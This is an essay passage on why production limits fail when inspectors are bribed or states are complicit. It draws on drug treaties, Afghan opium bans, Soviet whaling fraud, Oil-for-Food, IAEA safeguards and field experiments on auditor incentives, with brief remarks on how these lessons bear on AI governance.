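Drug manufacturers in the 1920s could shop around in the same way, but between countries. Even without a bribe, a host state has reason to welcome a factory, because the factory brings jobs, taxes and export earnings, while most of the addicts live elsewhere.

The Hague convention of 1912, the first treaty to limit drug manufacture, required governments to confine morphine, cocaine and heroin to "medical and legitimate purposes". UNODC's *Esters of Morphine* (1953) explains that the word "legitimate" made the clause ineffective, because a factory that obeyed its own country's laws counted as legitimate wherever its drugs ended up. Heroin output kept growing, and traffickers easily diverted huge quantities from lawful factories.

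The Geneva convention of 1925 was stricter, but it took until 1928 to come into force, and heroin was the only ester of morphine it named. Esters of morphine are made by combining morphine with an acid. Manufacturers switched to other esters, chiefly benzoylmorphine, which had no medical advantage and could easily be turned back into morphine. In 1928 they sent six tonnes of it to the port of Dairen, bound for China. The authorities seized 1,350 kilograms and the rest got through. The League of Nations estimated that about 36 tonnes of morphine reached the illicit market between 1925 and 1929, mostly in this form.

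The 1912 convention tried to cover new derivatives, but only once "generally recognized" research had shown them to be harmful, and no one was responsible for deciding which research qualified. The 1925 procedure for adding a drug took at least a year and a half and ended in a recommendation that each country could decline.

The trade shrank after governments tightened controls, which suggests that weak law and indifferent states, rather than bribery, had let it grow. German manufacturers converted 18.6 tonnes of morphine into drugs the convention did not cover in 1929. Germany then imposed controls, and the figure fell to 9.1 tonnes in 1930 and 4.1 in 1931, a level that UNODC considers consistent with medical demand for codeine and similar drugs. Switzerland brought in full controls in February 1930, and its total fell from 5.5 tonnes to 1.9 within a year. If manufacturers had been paying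 officials to ignore the law, a new law should have had less effect. However, the figures come from the governments' own returns and would not show secret production. UNODC lists the causes as gaps in the treaties, a few unscrupulous manufacturers, reluctance to take on obligations and slowness to act when the users were abroad.

### The estimates of 1931

A third convention tried to limit every country's drug manufacture. According to the text in the US State Department's *International Convention for Limiting the Manufacture and Regulating the Distribution* (1931), each government had to submit an estimate by 1 August of the drugs it would need the next year for medicine, conversion into other drugs and stocks. A Supervisory Body of four experts examined the estimates, wrote its own for countries that sent none and published them all by 1 November. A country could then manufacture what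 it needed within its estimates, plus whatever it had orders to export. If it made too much, it had to make less the following year.

The scheme also used exporting countries as a check on importers. If the returns showed that a country had received more than its estimate, the Permanent Central Board, which collected the statistics, notified every government that was party to the treaty. With a few exceptions, those governments had to stop authorising new exports to that country for the rest of the year. Every supplier would therefore refuse a country that tried to hoard drugs, and that would be much harder to get round than a refusal from one supplier.

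The host state, however, chose the number. The Supervisory Body could ask questions, though not about the government's own requirements, and could change an estimate only if the government agreed. In a memorandum that UNODC (1950) published, the staff of the two control bodies noted that an estimate they objected to stayed valid. They could only print their objection next to it, so a complicit state could submit a high estimate.

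The same staff reported that practically every manufacturing country broke its limit for some drug every year. Most of these breaches were technical. If a country estimated that its patients would need 100 kilograms of morphine, but they needed 110 and the factories made 110, the rules counted 10 kilograms as excess even though patients had used it all. The rules then carried that excess forward to the next year. The limit was also lenient towards serious offenders, because a country that had made several times its annual needs could erase the excess by closing its factories for a year.

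Calculating the limit required nine figures on actual movements of the drug and five estimates, and the staff doubted that many governments knew how to do it or knew that they were supposed to. Japan seemed to be the only country that had ever hit a limit exactly, for heroin, but its government supplied both the estimate and the return, so the match shows only that the two agree.

The national offices behind these figures varied a great deal. One small country's entire drug control service was an official without a secretary who went round the chemists' shops on a bicycle. UNODC blamed the failures on indifference, lack of money, poor laws and laws that nobody applied. Smugglers could easily bribe an official like that, but they would rarely need to.

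The memorandum attributes a sharp decline in the manufacture of morphine, heroin and cocaine to the statistics required under the 1925 convention. Control of raw opium was much worse because some of the most important growing countries sent poor figures or none. The memorandum identifies only one real alternative to national limits, replacing national factories with international ones under international control, but considers governments unready for it.

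### From Istanbul to Sofia

As the older manufacturing countries tightened their laws, the illicit trade used factories in countries that had not. In the early 1930s, Time magazine reported the findings of Thomas Russell, the British head of Cairo's police, who also ran Egypt's narcotics intelligence bureau and had agents abroad. After Turkey's president, Mustafa Kemal, closed three huge opium factories and ordered farmers to grow only what medicine and science required, the centre of the illegal trade moved from Istanbul to Sofia, Bulgaria, where Russell counted nine factories.

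The largest Bulgarian firm, Balkans Products, opened a new plant in October and produced 1,500 kilograms of heroin in two months, a rate of nine tonnes a year. Smugglers took all 1,500 kilograms to France and Germany in trunks with false bottoms.

Kemal's order worked, which suggests that the Turkish trade had depended more on the state's tolerance than on bribed inspectors. Russell's report, as Time describes it, does not mention bribes in either country. A government would find it hard to overlook nine factories, one of them new and run by a company with a public name, so the Bulgarian state seems more likely to have been complicit than betrayed by its own officials. The manufacturers may still have paid ministers or police, and Time's summary of the police report can't rule that out.

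Turkey's ban succeeded in Turkey, but Bulgaria's heroin makers offset some of its benefit to Egypt. The timber model applies here on a larger scale, because when one seller of permission leaves the market, the remaining sellers get more business. A treaty that persuades countries one at a time therefore increases the reward for holding out.

### Paying to keep a poppy field

The same pattern holds in the modern heroin trade. Paoli, Greenfield and Reuter (2009), in *The World Heroin Market*, distinguish countries by how strictly they enforce their drug laws. Strict enforcement forces growers and refiners to stay small and hidden, which is expensive, while lax enforcement lets them work openly and on a large scale. Illicit opium therefore comes overwhelmingly from a handful of countries, and pressure on one of them tends to move the crop elsewhere.

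Afghanistan was the main source of illicit opium for most of the past three decades. Between 2002 and 2021 its government was officially committed to eradicating poppies and had substantial foreign help. *Counternarcotics* (2018), a review by the US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), put American spending on this effort at $8.62 billion up to 2017 and found that no programme had lastingly reduced the crop. In 2017 farmers planted a record 328,000 hectares, and eradication teams destroyed 750, about 0.2 per cent.

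Provincial governors ran much of the eradication, and according to SIGAR, it tended to hit farmers who had neither political connections nor money for bribes. An official who chooses which fields to destroy can collect a lot in bribes even when the target is small. Suppose a governor has to destroy 100 of the 1,000 hectares in a district. He can threaten every farmer there, take bribes to spare their fields, and meet the target with the fields of farmers who couldn't pay.

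An inspector who measured the destroyed fields would find all 100 hectares and confirm that the governor had met his target, but would not detect that he had sold exemptions among the 900 hectares still standing. To detect those sales, the inspector would have to compare the owners of spared and destroyed fields. Alternatively, the inspector could prevent them by choosing the fields by lot beforehand, so that the governor had no exemptions to sell.

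### Bans that cut output

Some bans have worked, at least for a while. The Taliban's first ban, in 2000, cut the poppy area from about 82,000 hectares to 8,000 in one season, but farmers went back to the crop after the Taliban lost power in 2001. The Taliban announced a second ban in April 2022, after retaking the country, and the area fell 95 per cent, from 232,000 hectares to about 11,000 in 2023 (UN Information Service, 2024). UNODC's *Afghanistan Opium Survey 2025* (2025) records 12,800 hectares in 2024 and 10,200 in 2025.

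The Taliban enforced the ban themselves, not a treaty body or foreign adviser, and their decree achieved what billions of dollars had not. That is hard to reconcile with the view that bribery makes opium bans unenforceable in poor countries. A government that controls its territory and punishes disobedience can apparently stop most of its officials from selling permission, or make farmers too frightened to ask for it.

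The ban also made breaking it more profitable. ABC Color's *Afganistán multiplica por cinco la producción de opio pese al veto* (2026) reports that dried opium cost less than $100 a kilogram before the ban and averaged about $570 in 2025. A hectare of poppy earned about $10,000 in 2023, against $770 for wheat, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Afghanistan opium poppy cultivation surges despite gov't ban* (2026). Even so, the BBC's *Afghan opium crop plummets after Taliban ban* (2025) quotes praise in the survey for 2025 for the ban's "scale and durability".

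A year later the area had more than quadrupled, to 43,300 hectares, and production had risen from about 300 tonnes to just under 1,500. Better rain raised the average yield from 29 to about 34 kilograms a hectare, but most of the increase came from extra planting. Cultivation was still less than a fifth of its 2022 level. Bjelica (2026), in *Afghan Opium Poppy Cultivation on the Rise*, notes that Helmand province alone grew more in 2022 than the whole country did in 2026.

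Farmers told Bjelica about debts, water shortages and poor returns from legal crops, and UNODC attributes the continued cultivation to rural poverty and high opium prices. Farmers have become better at hiding poppies, which they now grow in small plots among cereals or behind compound walls, with staggered planting so that the fields don't all flower together. They would have less reason to do this if a small bribe were enough, which suggests that in many places the Taliban's officials are still enforcing the ban. But hiding a field might also reduce the number of officials a farmer has to pay.

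The Taliban put the true area at only about half of UNODC's estimate, because they say UNODC failed to subtract about 22,000 hectares that they destroyed in 2026. UNODC replies that its estimate already excludes those fields, ABC Color reports. The Taliban's account would mean that about 21,000 hectares survived, while UNODC's would mean that farmers planted around 65,000, if the Taliban destroyed as much as they claim. UNODC cannot take systematic measurements on the ground and has not been able to verify the eradication. Some eradication did take place in the north-eastern province of Badakhshan, where it set off protests in May and June in which several people died.

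Afghanistan's poppy crop has both shrunk and moved. Before the ban, the south-west grew most of it. The north-east now grows at least three quarters, mainly in mountainous Badakhshan. Some growers have left the country. Bjelica spoke to two Afghans who had gone to plant poppies in Pakistan's Balochistan and Iran's Sistan Baluchistan, and Khattak reports in *After Taliban Opium Ban, New Global Hub Emerges In Afghan Borderlands* that production has surged in both countries since the ban. Myanmar, which grew about 53,000 hectares in 2025, overtook Afghanistan as the largest producer.

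Even so, the UN's World Drug Report found in June that no country has made up for the Afghan decline, as KabulNow (2026) reported. Most of the ban's reduction has outlasted displacement to other countries, at least for the first three years. Old stocks have helped supply the market in the meantime, and UNODC expected them to last until about the end of 2026. After that, buyers will depend on new harvests, and the reward for any country or official willing to permit one could rise again.

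## When the host state itself breaks the limit

Whalers work on the high seas, so the state whose flag a ship flies takes the place of the host state. The Soviet Union was complicit in its fleet's illegal whaling for about thirty years. It put government inspectors on its ships, and some of them reported honestly that most of the catch was illegal, but their reports went to Moscow, where the ministry in charge wanted the whales anyway.

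### Quotas abroad, targets at home

Fifteen countries signed a whaling convention in 1946, and the International Whaling Commission (IWC) began meeting under it in 1949. Ivashchenko and Clapham's *Too Much Is Never Enough* covers the Soviet side of this history, using declassified industry reports and interviews with former whalers and scientists.

The IWC closed some seasons and areas, protected certain species, and banned the killing of calves, nursing mothers and undersized whales. It capped the Antarctic catch in *blue whale units*, based on oil yield. One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, 2.5 humpbacks or six sei whales. Each government policed its own ships and sent its catch figures to a statistical bureau. The convention barred the IWC from dividing the cap among countries, so the whaling nations divided it themselves, and in 1962 they agreed on a Soviet share of 20 per cent.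 In the 1962–63 season Soviet fleets took almost 34 per cent.

The State Planning Committee in Moscow gave the Soviet whaling industry production targets that ignored both the IWC's limits and the state of the whale stocks. Crews that met or beat the target earned bonuses of 25 to 60 per cent of their salary, and planners often turned one year's result into the next year's target. The jobs paid unusually well, and the fleets could easily replace most men who fell short. These incentives didn't depend on the rent that scarcity creates, because the state owned the ships and set its own prices, and the fleets didn't have to make a profit as long as they met the plan.

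### Honest inspectors, false returns

The national inspectors on the Dalniy Vostok, a factory ship in the North Pacific, kept candid records. In 1966 they wrote that the fleet had broken the rules in catching 4,391 of its 6,006 whales and could not have met its target with legal catches alone.

Two years later, inspectors on the same fleet tried to stop the killing of undersized sperm whales. The fleet found few other whales and asked Moscow what to do. A senior fisheries official told the inspectors in a coded telegram to join the captains in taking all measures to fulfil the plan, and the fleet began killing undersized whales on a large scale. Later, two telegrams arrived together. In one, the first vice-minister called the illegal catches unacceptable. In the other, two officials suggested adding 12,000 tons to the target. The inspectors used the first telegram to give captains and harpooners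 their strictest warning yet, and the captains then avoided nursing mothers so carefully that they caught nothing for three days, but in the end fulfilling the plan still took priority.

The Soviet whaling inspectors did most of what good inspectors should do. They looked for breaches, recorded them and sometimes prevented them. A second Soviet team sent to recount the whales would have confirmed their figures. The falsification happened afterwards, when the government sent the statistical bureau different numbers. To detect it, someone would have had to compare those numbers with the inspectors' internal reports, which were a crime to reveal.

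Ivashchenko and Clapham estimate that Soviet fleets killed about 534,000 whales and did not report roughly 179,000 of them. Most of the unreported whales came from the Antarctic.

| Species (Antarctic, 1946–86) | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Minke | 17,079 | 49,905 |
| Sei | 33,001 | 59,327 |
| Blue and pygmy blue | 3,651 | 13,035 |
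| Southern right | 4 | 3,368 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 |

Nobody is sure why the Soviets exaggerated their catch of fin whales, which they could hunt legally. They may have needed to report enough legal whales to account for the products they had made.

In two seasons, from 1959 to 1961, two Soviet fleets killed about 25,000 humpbacks. Shore stations in Australia and New Zealand ran out of whales and closed. The false returns also led the IWC to make a bad rule. In the North Pacific, Soviet crews killed large numbers of small female sperm whales and reported males instead. The IWC concluded that whalers were taking too many males and lowered the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to encourage them to hunt females, which had already suffered the most.

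### What other governments suspected

The Soviet Union had four fleets in the Antarctic by the early 1960s, although two could easily have caught its whole share. Other whalers saw Soviet ships there before the season opened and after it closed. The Soviets explained that the fleets were stopping in the tropics to train harpooners. They also returned two tags that scientists had fired into humpbacks, and said the tags came from a sperm whale and a fin whale.

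Three scientists who assessed the stocks for the IWC found the Soviet catch rates so erratic that they ignored most of them. A Soviet captain advised one of the three, Sidney Holt, not to waste too much time on the data. All of this pointed to cheating, though probably nobody abroad guessed the extent of it.

No government made a formal accusation at the IWC. Norwegian whalers and officials discussed the cheating in 1960 but feared that the Soviet Union would walk out if they raised it. The IWC also had no procedure for a country to report another's infractions, only its own.

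### Foreign observers from 1972

Norway proposed putting international observers on factory ships in 1954. The Soviet government had a good idea of the violations they would find on its ships. According to a secret Soviet fleet report from 1961, 60 per cent of the fleet's Antarctic catch broke the rules, and observers would put an end to those catches.

Soviet delegates usually delayed the plan for international observers rather than opposing it outright. They said discussion was pointless while some whaling countries remained outside the convention, and later that it had to wait until the five whaling governments had ratified their agreement on shares. After that, they wanted bigger shares before they would proceed. They also wanted only people from communist countries to observe Soviet ships. Japan often helped them delay. In the last four seasons before observers came aboard, the three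 Soviet Antarctic fleets took between 2,134 and 2,674 units a year against a quota of less than 1,000.

The observer scheme finally began in 1972, and large-scale illegal catches stopped. Observers were probably a major reason, but whales had also become scarce, and the IWC replaced blue whale units with separate limits for each species at about the same time.

Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell (2011) note in *Soviet Illegal Whaling* that some cheating continued even after Japan and the Soviet Union agreed to place observers on each other's fleets. Japan was buying Soviet whale meat, and its own coastal whalers were falsifying their records. At least some Japanese observers knew about illegal Soviet catches and went along with them. Clapham has pointed out that scientists had trusted the Soviet figures from after 1972 because they assumed the observers had ended the fraud.

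Other observers may have been honest but missed violations because they were in the wrong place. When a catcher boat killed a protected whale, its crew radioed ahead so that the factory ship's crew could distract the observer. Cutting up the whale took only about half an hour, according to Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought*. *New data on Soviet catches of blue (Balaenoptera musculus) and right whales* records that Soviet crews illegally killed at least 17 blue whales off Oregon and Washington in the observer scheme's first year.

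Ivashchenko and colleagues credit the full story to Soviet biologists who had kept secret records of the real catch. The Russian scientist Alexey Yablokov made the fraud public in 1994, seven years after the last Soviet fleet stopped whaling. The IWC still relied on countries to report on themselves and had no way to enforce its rules, according to Science magazine. The Norwegian whale scientist Lars Walløe told the magazine that whalers now hunt for meat instead of oil and so have less incentive to cheat on that scale.

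### The *Essex* affair

The United Nations used outside inspectors in Iraq from the start. After six years of sanctions, Iraq resumed exporting oil in December 1996 under the Oil-for-Food Programme. Iraq could choose its customers, but the UN had to approve the price and quantity, and the money went into a UN-controlled account to be spent mainly on humanitarian goods. The programme limited exports rather than production, but the inspectors had a similar task because they had to measure a state's output on its own territory while the state tried to hide some of it.

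The UN later set up an inquiry under Paul Volcker, a former head of the US Federal Reserve. The Independent Inquiry Committee's *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005) calculated that Iraq collected $1.8 billion in illicit payments under the programme. Oil surcharges brought in $229 million of this, and suppliers of humanitarian goods paid most of the rest in fake fees for transport and after-sales service.

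Saybolt, a Dutch company, inspected the oil that Iraq exported through two terminals. Flow meters recorded the oil leaving Ceyhan, in Turkey. The offshore platform at Mina al-Bakr, in Iraq, had no meters, so the UN had to rely solely on Saybolt's inspectors, who measured the oil in a ship's tanks after loading.

In May 2001 the tanker *Essex* loaded 1.8 million barrels in Iraq with UN approval. After the inspectors measured that cargo, the pumps started again and added more than 200,000 barrels, and the Iraqis issued a second set of shipping papers for them. The same thing happened in August. A small French company, Ibex, had bought the oil from Iraq with finance from Trafigura, a large trading firm. Iraq made nearly €9.4 million from the extra barrels.

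Several Iraqi officials told the inquiry that their government had paid Saybolt's team leader on the platform to keep quiet. They said he was to get cash and 2 per cent of the proceeds. The inquiry concluded that he had received $105,819 and that the oil minister had authorised it. The team leader denied taking any money or knowing about the extra oil, and Trafigura said it was a victim of a scheme between Ibex and Iraq.

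If the inquiry was right, the bribe cost Iraq little more than 1 per cent of what it earned. By the formula for bribe-proof pay, an inspector who saw a 10 per cent chance of discovery would lose on average by accepting $105,819 only if his job was worth more than about $1 million to him. Foreign inspectors, unlike local ones, have no duty to obey the host government, but it can still bribe them. A government can also offer favours that a private smuggler can't. Iraq's oil minister, for example, wrote a letter to help the team leader take cash out of the country.

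The UN learned of the scheme from the ship's captain, Theofanis Chiladakis, who wrote to it and enclosed copies of both sets of shipping papers. His letter reached the UN's oil overseers on 9 October 2001, and they shared it with Saybolt within a day. Benon Sevan, who ran the programme, waited nearly two weeks before telling the Security Council's sanctions committee, so that Iraq could respond first. Iraq's ambassador replied that his government had found nothing to support the allegation.

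Sevan's office let Saybolt investigate itself, although a UN lawyer warned that the UN had a duty to investigate. Saybolt relied largely on its team leader's denials and cleared him, and the office adopted the finding. According to the inquiry, Iraq made its last payment to the team leader in March 2002, five months after the captain's letter. Saybolt did not suspend him until February 2005.

Awarding the inspection contract created another opening for corruption. The inquiry's earlier *Third Interim Report* covers UN procurement officer Alexander Yakovlev and the solicitation of a bribe over the oil inspection contract. The Los Angeles Times' *Volcker Probe Finds ‘Tainted’ Deals in ‘Oil-for-Food’ Program* reported that the inquiry had already found that the UN hired Saybolt for political reasons that overrode its own rules. Saybolt told the U.S. Senate that it had won the contract in a competitive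 bid.

Even honest inspectors at the terminals could see only part of the trade, because much of the oil Iraq smuggled went to neighbouring countries without passing a UN inspector. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a CIA estimate that Iraq made $10.9 billion from smuggling oil, more than a thousand times what it earned from the *Essex*.

### How nuclear safeguards work

Nuclear safeguards are designed for the possibility that the state itself will cheat. Almost every country has promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and the IAEA checks that these countries don't divert the uranium and plutonium in their civilian programmes. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb.

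The system begins with accounting. The operator of a nuclear plant measures its material, and the state sends the IAEA an itemised list. As Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026) explains, the list gives the type, quantity, form and location of everything on site and notes any changes since the last report. The IAEA then calculates

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

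Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kilograms of plutonium, receives 500 and ships 480. It should have 320 left. If inspectors find 312, then 8 kilograms appear to be missing. But a 1 per cent error in measuring the receipts and another in measuring the shipments would together produce a typical discrepancy of about 7 kilograms, so the shortfall may only be measurement error. The more material a plant handles, the easier it is to hide a bomb's worth of plutonium within that error.

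Inspectors check the list by choosing items at random to count, weigh and test. If a state has emptied eight of 100 canisters and inspectors open 25, they have about a 91 per cent chance of finding at least one empty canister. If it has emptied only one, their chance is 25 per cent. Random checks therefore work best against large diversions, provided that the list includes every canister in the country.

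The IAEA can't keep someone beside every canister, so it uses seals and cameras between visits. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it can't prevent it. Before using one common type, a metal cap, the IAEA photographs the scratches inside it. Inspectors later send the cap back to headquarters, where technicians compare it with the photograph to check that the state hasn't swapped it for a copy. Cameras show whether anyone has moved the material. The observers on the whaling ships had no similar tools to cover the half-hours when they were elsewhere.

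Environmental samples provide evidence that a state can't easily remove. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cotton cloth, and laboratories look for microscopic particles whose composition shows the uranium's enrichment level. The particles may not show who enriched the uranium, however. When inspectors found highly enriched particles in Iran in 2003, Iran blamed secondhand equipment from abroad, and the IAEA later concluded that much of the contamination had probably come from that equipment.

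The IAEA also compares the state's declarations with its own inspectors' findings and with outside information, such as trade data, news reports, scientific papers and tips from other governments. Krawec considers this overlap the main reason the system works, and suggests an AI treaty could require a similar inventory of chips. In the Soviet whaling case, comparing catch returns with independent sales records might have revealed the fraud much earlier.

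### Iraq's undeclared sites

In Iraq, these methods missed work on uranium enrichment when inspectors used them only where the state invited them. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and confirmed that the declared reactor fuel was in place. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium in other buildings at the same centre, and engineers were building an enrichment plant elsewhere.

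Iraq did not need to bribe the inspectors, who gave correct answers about the fuel. The IAEA could request a *special inspection* if it thought a state's information was inadequate, but it had not used this power to look for undeclared sites. It learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council gave inspectors the power to go almost anywhere. Even then, Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing lorries carrying enrichment equipment away.

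The IAEA's main response was the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that its board approved in 1997. More than 140 states have since brought it into force. A state that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, factories that make parts for enrichment machines, research that uses no nuclear material and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already at the site and want to see another building. They can also ask to take environmental samples at places the state has not declared. If the state can't let them in, it must try to satisfy them another way, such as by giving them access next door.

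The inspectors still have to know where to request access. The Protocol makes tips like the one that exposed Iran more useful, because it allows the IAEA to follow them up quickly. It also makes a secret programme harder to hide, because the state must conceal suppliers and workshops as well as uranium. But accepting the Protocol is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2006 and again in 2021.

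Under the IAEA's standard agreement, a government can also reject any proposed inspector and later withdraw its consent to one it has accepted. The Additional Protocol makes rejection slightly harder by treating three months of silence as consent. If repeated refusals obstruct inspections, the IAEA's board can take up the matter.

Governments have a fair reason to want the power to reject inspectors, since an inspector might be a spy. But they can also use it to remove the inspectors who know their facilities best. In 2023 Iran barred several IAEA inspectors, about a third of the agency's most experienced staff for that country. A government that had bribed an inspector could keep him and reject his colleagues. How an inspectorate chooses and rotates its staff therefore matters as much when the violator is a complicit state as when it is a poppy farmer.

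### After detection

A state deciding whether to break a limit has to consider what other states will do if they find out. Let B be its gain from the breach, d the chance of detection, r the chance that other states respond and S the cost of their response. The breach pays if

B > d × r × S

Suppose a state would gain $1 billion by breaching the limit and sanctions would cost it $10 billion. If inspectors detect 90 per cent of breaches but other governments respond to only a tenth of those, the expected cost is $900 million, and the breach is still profitable. If inspectors detect only half of breaches but governments respond to half of those, the expected cost rises to $2.5 billion. Better inspection can't make up for governments that ignore breaches, as they did with Soviet whaling.

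In the *Essex* case, authorities in Curaçao stopped the tanker from unloading its second cargo, which put some of the buyers' money at risk. Customs officers and prosecutors in four countries opened investigations, but by October 2005 the inquiry knew of no charges against any company or person. Iraq was already under sanctions, so the UN had little left to threaten it with.

The exposure of Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002 led to Security Council sanctions and years of negotiation. In 2015, as Wasil and colleagues recount, Iran agreed to restrict its programme and accept extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran then gradually abandoned the restrictions.

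The bargain also requires the state to believe that it will escape punishment if it complies. The formula leaves this belief out, and the American withdrawal weakened it. In June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined in, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the inspectors. Whatever damage the attacks did to the programme, they also left the IAEA knowing less about where Iran's enriched uranium was.

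A state can also respond to detection by ending the inspections. Russia halted American inspections under the New START nuclear arms treaty in 2022. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States declared Russia in breach and later revoked its inspectors' visas, but could not make Russia reopen its bases to inspectors.

In 1992, samples and measurements from North Korea's plutonium plant contradicted the country's account of how much plutonium it had separated, and satellite images showed two undeclared sites that might hold nuclear waste. The IAEA requested a special inspection in February 1993. North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A deal with the United States froze its reactor from 1994 but collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006, fourteen years after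 the IAEA found the discrepancy.

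## Choosing, paying and checking inspectors

A government that wants honest reports can change who chooses its inspectors, who pays them and who checks their work. Researchers tested all three changes together in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid their own pollution auditors since 1996.

### Gujarat's pollution auditors

That year Gujarat's High Court ordered the state's dirtier plants to hire outside auditors, who had to visit three times a year, measure the plant's smoke and wastewater, and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. As safeguards, the court limited each audit team to 15 plants a year, required audit firms to give up a plant after three years in a row, and allowed the board to strike off auditors who filed false reports.

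But an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the client. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported. The board thought the reports were unreliable and made little use of them.

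The researchers and the board randomly chose 233 of the 473 plants that needed audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, and reformed the audits at those plants. They assigned auditors to the plants by lot and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced backchecks of 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose figures came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

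Late in the second year, the researchers also sent backcheckers to some plants that were still under the old system. At these plants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed the plant obeying a limit. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, but the backcheckers found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with fewer than a fifth of the backcheckers' readings. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, so auditors were probably writing down a safe number instead of measuring.

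The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, though auditors still reported too many readings just under the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the reformed plants than at the others. Because these were the same firms, the improvement came mostly from the new incentives.

Six months after the last audits, pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than at the others. For organic waste in water, that would be a difference of about 43 milligrams a litre, at plants that averaged 191 against a limit of 30. Almost all of the reduction came from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed.

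The board's penalties explain this pattern. The board threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where its inspectors found the plant slightly over a limit, but in over 70 per cent of cases where they found it at more than ten times the limit. Honest audits therefore gave the worst polluters a good reason to clean up but put little pressure on the rest.

### Which part of the reform worked

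The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every reformed plant got the whole package and there were too few plants to test the parts separately. The parts also depend on one another. Without backchecks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still take a bribe. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in work. And an auditor assigned by lot would have to skimp on sampling if the fee didn't cover it.

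Two results give clues about individual parts of the reform. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Auditors at plants under the old system also became more accurate after a backcheck there, perhaps because they realised they could be checked again.

More inspections alone seem to have done less to reduce pollution. The version of *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote for the project's funder describes a parallel experiment that doubled the board's own inspections from two to four a year. Inspectors cited more violations, but in preliminary results pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance.

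The auditors were more honest than bribery theory would predict. A team that audited 15 plants at the new rate would take in about $13,500 a year. If it expected to lose five years of this income whenever a backcheck exposed a false report, each false report would cost it $13,500 on average. A mill owner facing a power cut could probably have paid more. The experiment may have ended before plants learned which auditors they could still bribe. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effects could weaken over time, for example if backcheckers began colluding with auditors.

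The reform also had a regulator that wanted accurate audits. The board helped design the reform and, in the year before it began, had cut off water or power to about 10 per cent of the plants. Under a complicit government, honest audits would have been ignored, as the Soviet whaling inspectors' reports were. Even in Gujarat, about three in ten plants filed no audit, with or without the reform.

Backchecks would be harder for an AI training run, which may be over before the second inspector arrives.

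### Auditing every village road

In Gujarat, backcheckers re-measured a fifth of the readings. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) tested the effect of making an audit certain. The study covered 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a dirt road with government money, typically about $8,800. Normally a village had a 4 per cent chance of an audit by the central government. Olken randomly chose 283 villages and had officials tell them, before construction started, that auditors would come.

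To measure theft, Olken sent engineers to dig samples out of the finished roads and estimate how much material was in them. Surveyors checked local prices and asked villagers what they had earned. The team compared the real cost of each road with the village's accounts. It also built test roads to find out how much sand and gravel is lost during construction when none is stolen.

On average, 24 per cent of the money was missing. The promise of an audit reduced the missing share by about 8 percentage points, so the auditors were not simply taking a cut of the stolen money. But nearly 20 per cent was still missing in villages that knew an audit was coming. The auditors mostly found faulty procedures rather than proof of theft, and prosecutions were rare. The main threat was that auditors would read out their findings at a village meeting.

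In the k/q condition, q is the chance of catching a false report, and visiting every site doesn't bring it to 100 per cent if a visit rarely produces proof. Officials can also switch to corruption that auditors are less likely to punish. In the audited villages, officials gave more of the construction jobs to their own relatives.

### Moving inspectors around

A briber can't sue an official who takes the money and does nothing in return, so the two have to trust each other, which usually takes time. Germany's federal government regularly moves staff between posts partly to keep that trust from forming. *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (Abbink) tested the idea in a laboratory. Each participant played either a firm that could offer a bribe or an official who could do the firm a favour at other people's expense. Some participants kept the same partner throughout, while others were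 paired at random every round. Changing partners significantly reduced the size of the bribes and the number of harmful favours.

In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, Bühren (2020) found that officials in both countries were more likely to keep a bribe without returning the favour when it came from a stranger.

Trust matters less when the official returns the favour immediately, as when an inspector signs a false report in front of the producer, who then pays. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020) studied officials who had committed themselves to returning the favour in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*. Rotating officials didn't change how many firms offered bribes, but officials accepted a smaller share of them and made fewer harmful decisions. Rotation therefore seems to reduce corruption in other ways besides destroying trust.

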